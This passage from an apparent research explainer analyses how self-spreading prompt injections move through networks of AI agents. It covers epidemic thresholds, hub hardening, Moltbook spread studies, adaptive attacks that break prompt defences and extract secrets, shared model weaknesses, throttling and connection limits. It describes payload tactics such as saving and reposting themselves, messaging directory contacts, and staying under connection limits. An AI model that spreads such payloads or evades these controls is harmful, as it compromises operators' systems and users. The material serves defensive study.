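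The warning could also interfere with an orchestrator's job, which is to pass requests on to other agents. An orchestrator that took the warning literally might refuse to tell its workers about a legitimate change of plan. The agents in the chains did not have this job, and Papadopoulos and colleagues did not report how often the warning blocked legitimate requests. For orchestrators, the warning would probably have to distinguish between instructions given by the user or operator and those found in a worker's output.

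### No successful spread on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts written up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which halved the number of posts, and used keywords to find about 35,000 that might be attempts to spread an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as real attempts. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with these attempts.

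In nearly all of the clusters that at first looked like epidemics, a few accounts had written most of the posts. The clearest example was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum, save the invitation in memory and include its full text in all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at nearly the same times, produced most of the traffic. A few other agents reposted the invitation, but new posts stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting, so the infection had spread only one step.

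The one partial exception was an invented religion called Crustafarianism, which stayed active a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. People had shared it widely elsewhere online, so some of that activity may have come from human owners.

An experiment with a simulated social network supports the same conclusion. Extensive searches using Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no post that could spread beyond the first agent by persuasion alone. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and those that reposted the payload mixed it with other text they had read. These results suggest that prompts spread less easily on an open site full of unrelated text than through a chain of private conversations. They do not rule out less obvious forms of spread, because the Moltbook search covered only posts and relied on fairly explicit wording.

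### Attackers who adapt

The search for a way past the warning was small compared with recent tests of other defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) used an attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. It found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they had been told to keep. Sonnet held out longest, but its complete immunity to mind viruses evidently did not protect it against requests for secrets.

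Only a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. It had to recognize a known secret, which is easier than recognizing a payload that can take any form. But some payloads must be copied exactly to spread, so a program could compare an agent's outgoing messages with the untrusted text it has just read and hold back long identical passages. This would also block legitimate quotations, and nobody seems to have tested it against self-replicating prompts.

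Defences that add text to the prompt have a particularly poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested one that marks which parts of the input to trust and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. An automated attacker that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human testers found hundreds of working attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. The mind-virus warning is also added text. Its task is easier because it only has to stop payloads that spread, but 150 attempts on one small model are too few to treat it as an exception.

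*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 11.5 percentage points more often than fixed ones. Some of the defences that had done best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

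A doubling like the one on Qwen3-4B can be enough to cause an outbreak. If adaptation raised the leak from 10% to 20%, the threshold in the network of 1,000 agents would fall from 0.192 to 0.138 with only the hubs protected, and from 0.428 to 0.214 with all agents protected. At a spreading rate of 0.25, protecting all agents would contain the original payload but not the adapted one.

Payloads may adapt without an attacker's help. When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action payloads through 20 steps, all four survived, and some altered versions of two of them infected new agents more often than the originals. These versions arose when agents edited the text before saving it, for example by adding a list of earlier agents that had endorsed it. A defence that stops only some versions leaves the ones best able to get past it.

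### Hubs that fail together

A payload that infects one agent is likely to infect others that run the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this shared weakness undermines redundancy, because a backup agent can fail on the same input as the agent it replaces. The problem is worse for contagion than for ordinary errors, because a payload from an infected worker has already worked on that worker's model.

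Using several models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4 attacks, which fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on answers from the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Breaking a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, took 3.3 attacks at first, 3.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers and 1.7 after further training on answers from a Claude model.

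In a group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average individual resistance fell by 5.3%. Testing one model at a time would largely have missed the change. The attacks made models answer harmful requests, and the search for them had full access to open models. The figures therefore show how shared training can create shared weaknesses, but they don't predict how many hubs one injection would infect.

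Knowing which company made each model doesn't reliably tell you which models will fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same company and among larger models. In simulated financial markets, however, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies failed together more than two weak ones from the same company. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of input that led five models to misbehave. Each pair among three Claude models shared about half of their combined problem areas, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 shared 69% of theirs. The payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, but failed on Sonnet, a larger Claude model.

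Dividing the hubs between models with completely separate weaknesses can still leave enough exposed hubs to sustain an infection. Suppose five of the ten hubs in the network of 1,000 run one model and five run another, and a payload always works on the first model and never on the second. The threshold for that payload is 0.075, compared with 0.192 if the hubs ran ten different models and only one hub was exposed.

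Different models are more useful when each payload has to get past more than one of them. If every hub has two filters that each independently miss 10% of payloads, only 1% get through and the threshold is 0.295. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining detectors that work in different ways because an attacker then has to evade all of them with the same text. Inspecting every message twice may be practical for ten hubs, but probably not for a thousand agents.

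## What happens when the connections keep changing?

A list of hubs is useful only while the agents on it remain hubs. In many agent systems the connections change within a single task, so an operator who hardens last week's best-connected agents may leave most of today's hubs exposed. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani left such changes out of their 2002 model, though they noted that a realistic model would have to account for how often connections form and how long they last. A defender can avoid outdated lists by hardening each agent when it becomes a hub, but this works only on a platform that can monitor and control the connections.

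### How agent networks change

An orchestrator may create a sub-agent for one job and delete it afterwards. If the sub-agent returns a single result, it has one chance to pass on a payload, and deleting it also deletes everything in its context window. In the SIS model, this is a very fast recovery, which helps the defender. But the result stays in the orchestrator's context, and the next sub-agent can read any file the deleted one wrote. A sub-agent can also create its own sub-agents, which makes it an orchestrator that was not on any list of agents to protect.

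In some systems, a model reads each message during the run and chooses which agent should handle it next, so the same team may work as a chain on one task and as a hub-and-spoke on another. These systems provide little data for rankings such as MESA's, which need repeated test runs over the same channels. However, if one component reads every message to route it, that component remains a hub throughout, and an operator can harden it without knowing where the messages will go.

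An infected agent with messaging tools can also open new connections. Temporary agents and flexible routing change the network for reasons unrelated to any attack, but a payload can include instructions on whom to contact, which lets the attacker help shape the network the defender is trying to protect.

### Payloads that create connections

Computer worms have shaped the networks they spread through for decades. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* says the way a worm finds its targets "defines a topology". Many email viruses sent themselves to everyone in the victim's address book. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) mapped the address books of 16,881 people at a large university. If every recipient caught the virus, an outbreak could reach about 54% of these people. Protecting the 10% with the largest address books reduced the largest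 possible outbreak to almost nothing, while protecting people at random did little.

That result depends on the virus using address books. In 2004, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, compared an address-book virus with one that takes its targets from recently exchanged emails. Stopping the second virus would require protecting about 87% of users, starting with the best connected. The two figures come from different organizations, a university and a company department, so the method of spreading may not explain the whole difference. Protecting the best-connected computers first works even less well against a worm that tries random internet addresses, because every computer has about the same number of possible contacts and there are no hubs to protect. Balthrop and colleagues warned that if targeted protection became effective,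 virus writers could change how their viruses find victims.

A payload could change its method just as easily, for example by telling its host to look up agents in a directory and message them all. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, ten hubs have 100 connections each and the other 990 agents have four each. Making all ten hubs immune raises the epidemic threshold from 0.043 to 0.313. If every infected agent also opens connections to 20 agents chosen at random, and these transmit the payload as well as the old ones do, the threshold falls back to 0.043 and the entire benefit of protecting the hubs is lost. No published test seems to have measured how many new contacts a payload can get a real agent to make.

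Balthrop and colleagues proposed throttling, a defence that limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time and does not depend on the shape of the network. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new web servers per second, whereas a normal computer contacts at most about one. A limit of one per second would slow the worm by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would instead take more than a year. In the network of 1,000 agents, limiting each infected agent to two new contacts before it recovers would keep the threshold at about 0.19.

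Throttling works only if normal traffic looks different from an infection. An orchestrator may need to contact 30 new sub-agents within a few seconds, so the throttle would have to exempt sub-agents that the orchestrator created. Throttling also does nothing against a payload that travels in ordinary replies to existing contacts. And if only some agents are throttled, the rest can still spread the payload at full speed.

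### How quickly a list of hubs loses its value

Suppose a fifth of the hubs lose most of their connections each day and other agents take their place. After a week, 21% (0.8⁷) of the agents on the original list are still hubs. The table shows the results of the leaky-protection formula for the network of 1,000 agents if protection is perfect but stays with the agents that first received it.

| Age of the list | Hubs still protected | Epidemic threshold |
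|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 0.313 |
| 1 day | 80% | 0.138 |
| 2 days | 64% | 0.096 |
| 3 days | 51% | 0.077 |
| 7 days | 21% | 0.052 |
| No protection | 0% | 0.043 |

Almost two-thirds of the benefit disappears on the first day. A single exposed hub adds 10 to the average squared degree, while the 990 ordinary agents together add only 16, so the first few hubs to lose protection account for most of the loss. After a week the operator still runs ten filters, but the threshold is close to what it would be without any.

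The turnover rate of a fifth is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it for agents. For comparison, *From Centrality to Temporary Fame* (Braha and Bar-Yam, 2006) studied email among 57,158 users of a university mail server over 113 days and listed the 1,000 people with the most correspondents on each day. On average, the lists for two different days shared only 27% of their names. In the example above, a list would take about six days to become that inaccurate.

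A longer record still missed most of the hubs on an average weekday. The 1,000 people with the most correspondents over the whole 113 days made up 41% of that day's top 1,000, even though the long record included the day itself. Braha and Bar-Yam concluded that protecting hubs would have much less effect than earlier work had suggested, and that defenders need to follow the changes and vaccinate accordingly. *A dynamic model of time-dependent complex networks (2009)* describes hubs of this kind as "popular today, anonymous tomorrow". They appear and vanish too quickly to have grown the way hubs do in the Barabási-Albert network.

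But Braha and Bar-Yam compared rankings and did not simulate an epidemic. Someone who sends a lot of email three days a week drops out of the top 1,000 on the other days and then returns. Protecting that person is still worthwhile. In the table, though, a hub that drops out never comes back. A defender needs to know whether an agent's general level of activity lasts, and a low overlap between two days' rankings does not settle that.

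### What past contacts reveal about future ones

*Temporal Networks* (2011), a review of networks that change over time, notes that past contacts can guide vaccination only if contacts are repeated. Later work has tested how well this holds, in one case using a model in which no connection lasts.

Liu, Perra and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Contagion Processes in Time-Varying Networks*, gave each node a fixed activity rate *a*, the chance that it becomes active in a given time step. An active node connects to *m* others at random, and all connections disappear before the next step. An infection persists if the average number of transmissions an infected node makes before recovering is above

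2⟨a⟩ / (⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩)

This threshold is 1 if all nodes are equally active, and it falls as activity varies more between nodes, just as unequal degrees lower the threshold on a fixed network. Protecting a random share *p* of the nodes divides the threshold by 1 − *p*.

Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 nodes whose activity followed a power law with an exponent of 2.2, which puts the threshold at about 0.38. When infected nodes made 0.81 transmissions on average, immunizing the most active 1% of nodes ended the epidemic. Random immunization would have to cover about 54% of nodes, according to the formula. They also tested a version of acquaintance immunization, in which they observed random nodes for a while and immunized one contact of each. This worked much better than random immunization but less well than targeting the most active nodes. The three strategies ranked in the same order on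 records of almost five million phone calls among 93,190 people.

So targeting can work even when every connection is new, provided the same nodes stay active. This model cannot show how much less effective targeting becomes when the ranking is outdated, because activity rates never change and a ranking based on past activity is as good as a current one. The changing connections also help the defender, because a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other only if their connections last. SIS and SIR epidemics therefore have the same threshold in this model.

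In *Exploiting temporal network structures of human interaction to effectively immunize populations*, Lee, Rocha and colleagues (2010) ran a stricter test on real contact records. They used the first three-quarters of the contacts to choose whom to vaccinate and simulated the outbreak on the last quarter. Both of their methods pick a person at random. "Recent" then vaccinates that person's latest contact, while "Weight" favours the most frequent one.

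The better method depended on how long people stayed. In a set of email accounts, 48% of users were present at both the start and end of the record, and Weight worked best. On a dating site, in a network of sex workers and their clients, and among hospital patients, the figure was 1% or less, and Recent worked best. When most people leave, a frequent contact from long ago has probably gone, while a recent one may still be around. In a system whose temporary sub-agents come and go like the hospital patients, a defender working from message logs should probably follow the latest messages. In a stable team, counting messages over a longer period should work better.

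Lee and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary acquaintance immunization, and the better of the two usually outperformed it. They did not compare either method with a ranking based on future contacts, so their results do not show how much each loses by relying on past contacts.

Starnini, Machens and colleagues (2013) came closest to measuring that loss in *Immunization strategies for epidemic processes in time-varying contact networks*. They used wearable-sensor records of face-to-face contacts among 84 to 416 people at three conferences and in a hospital ward. They ranked people by their contacts during an initial training period, immunized those at the top, and measured how much longer an infection took to reach half the population.

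A short training period was enough. With 5% of the people immunized, the benefit stopped growing once training covered about a fifth of the recording. With 20% immunized, it stopped growing at about two-fifths. Choosing people by their number of contacts worked much better than Recent or Weight, neither of which clearly beat acquaintance immunization on these data.

Many people who had a lot of contacts in one period had few in the next. To see how this affected immunization, Starnini and colleagues shuffled the times of the contacts, which kept each person's total but spread it evenly over the recording. Immunization then delayed the infection more than it had with the real timing. They show the difference in graphs but don't give a single figure for it. The difference may understate the problem, because their outbreaks started at various times and so could include contacts that were also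 used in the ranking.

The human data suggest that an old ranking becomes less useful but is still far better than choosing at random. It is uncertain how far this applies to agents, because people at a conference stay for days, while an operator can replace a whole team of agents between tasks.

### Do Moltbook's hubs last?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting hubs on Moltbook from its launch in late January to 8 February 2026. For each day, they drew a graph of who had commented on whom and calculated each agent's PageRank, which is high if the agent receives comments from other high-scoring agents. They then sorted the day's scores, found the largest gap between consecutive scores, and called every agent above it a supernode.

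The number of supernodes stayed below ten, and different agents held these positions on different days. The top agents' share of total PageRank fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Li and colleagues concluded that no fixed group of agents had lasting influence. They did not report what proportion of supernodes changed each day, so their study cannot replace the one-fifth assumed in the example.

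Part of the result reflects how fast the site was growing. The first daily graph had 19 agents, and the graph a week later had 23,262. With only 19 agents, the top ten must hold more than half of all PageRank, so the early fall in concentration is partly due to the growing number of agents. The method also finds at least one supernode every day, even if the scores are almost equal, and a small change in scores can move the largest gap. The list of supernodes could therefore change more than the agents' actual influence did.

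Data from a platform's first 12 days can show that early hubs do not automatically keep their position while thousands of newcomers arrive, but not whether hubs become stable once growth stops or how long an established hub lasts. Moltbook has since lost most of its active agents, so its current hub turnover could be quite different.

PageRank also identifies only the agents whose posts attract attention, not those that read the most. Two accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote 18% of all comments in the period, and both were among the ten accounts that received the most comments. Li and colleagues did not check whether the busiest commenters were the same from day to day, which a defender would want to know before giving up on a list of agents to protect.

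Mukherjee and colleagues appear to disagree, since they describe hub formation on Moltbook as accelerating over 30 days. But their published figures cover the whole period and do not follow individual agents. Both descriptions could be accurate if attention becomes concentrated on a few agents each day but those agents keep changing.

A defender would have to identify Moltbook's hubs from the platform's own records, because asking the agents would not help. Li and colleagues published 45 posts in which a newcomer asked for notable posts, accounts to follow or general orientation. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid references to other accounts or posts.

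### Hardening whichever agent becomes a hub

The best way to handle turnover is to assign hardening to positions in the network rather than to particular agents. Starnini and colleagues suggest that some people in their data kept many contacts because of their role, such as nurses on a ward or senior scientists at a conference. A hospital that vaccinates every nurse on the first day of work does not need a new contact survey each week. Similarly, a platform could harden any agent as soon as it creates a sub-agent and so becomes an orchestrator.

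Choosing which agents to protect by connection count covers hubs that have no special role. Newman and colleagues raised an early version of this idea by asking how large a personal address book could grow before it deserved the same protection as a central database. On an agent platform, any agent with ten or more connections could get a filter. In the network of 1,000 agents, this rule would cover all ten hubs, whichever agents were hubs on a given day, and none of the ordinary agents.

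The platform has to harden new hubs quickly. If two of the ten hubs change each day and hardening takes an hour, there is an unprotected hub for about two hours a day, and the threshold during that time is 0.192 instead of 0.313. A prompt that can cross a population in a dozen messages might need much less than two hours. It is safer to hold an agent's new connection until the filter is running.

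Hardening an agent quickly is not enough if it is already infected when it reaches the limit. Filtering its incoming messages would be too late, so the hardening also has to cover its outgoing messages. The overall state of the outbreak matters too, since the share of nodes that a defender must immunize in *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* depends on how many are infected when immunization starts.

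An attacker who knows the limit can also stay below it. With a limit of ten, an infected agent that has four connections can open five more and still be under the limit. If every infected agent did this, the threshold would be about 0.12, even with all the hubs immune. With a limit of 20, it would be about 0.055. Counting connections therefore works best together with throttling, which restricts new connections even when an agent is below the limit.

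For any of this to work, the platform must track every route between agents, which means recording each message, each new sub-agent, and each shared file that one agent writes and another reads. It should also add up the connections of an agent and all the sub-agents it has created. Otherwise an infected agent could create ten sub-agents with four contacts each and reach 40 agents without any of them passing the limit. Connections that an agent neither opened nor answered should probably not count towards its total, or an infected agent could use up the operator's supply of filters by messaging hundreds of others.

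The platform must also be able to change what an agent can do. A company that runs all its agents in one framework can insert a filter, remove a tool or switch a new orchestrator to a more resistant model. Moltbook's operator could screen posts and limit how often an account writes, but it cannot alter the agents' models or system prompts because the agents run on their owners' machines.

Turnover matters least for measures that every agent can have from the start. If the template for new agents includes a warning about self-spreading instructions, a sub-agent has that protection from its first message, whether or not it later becomes a hub. In the network of 1,000 agents, protection that is 90% effective everywhere gives a threshold of 0.428 no matter which agents are the hubs. That figure assumes that infected agents use only their existing connections. If each of them could also message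 20 agents chosen at random, the threshold would drop to about 0.31, so a limit on new contacts is useful even when every agent is protected.

Agents with an email account or a command line can reach others outside the platform, where the operator cannot count connections. The operator then has to restrict the tool itself, for example by allowing email only to approved addresses.
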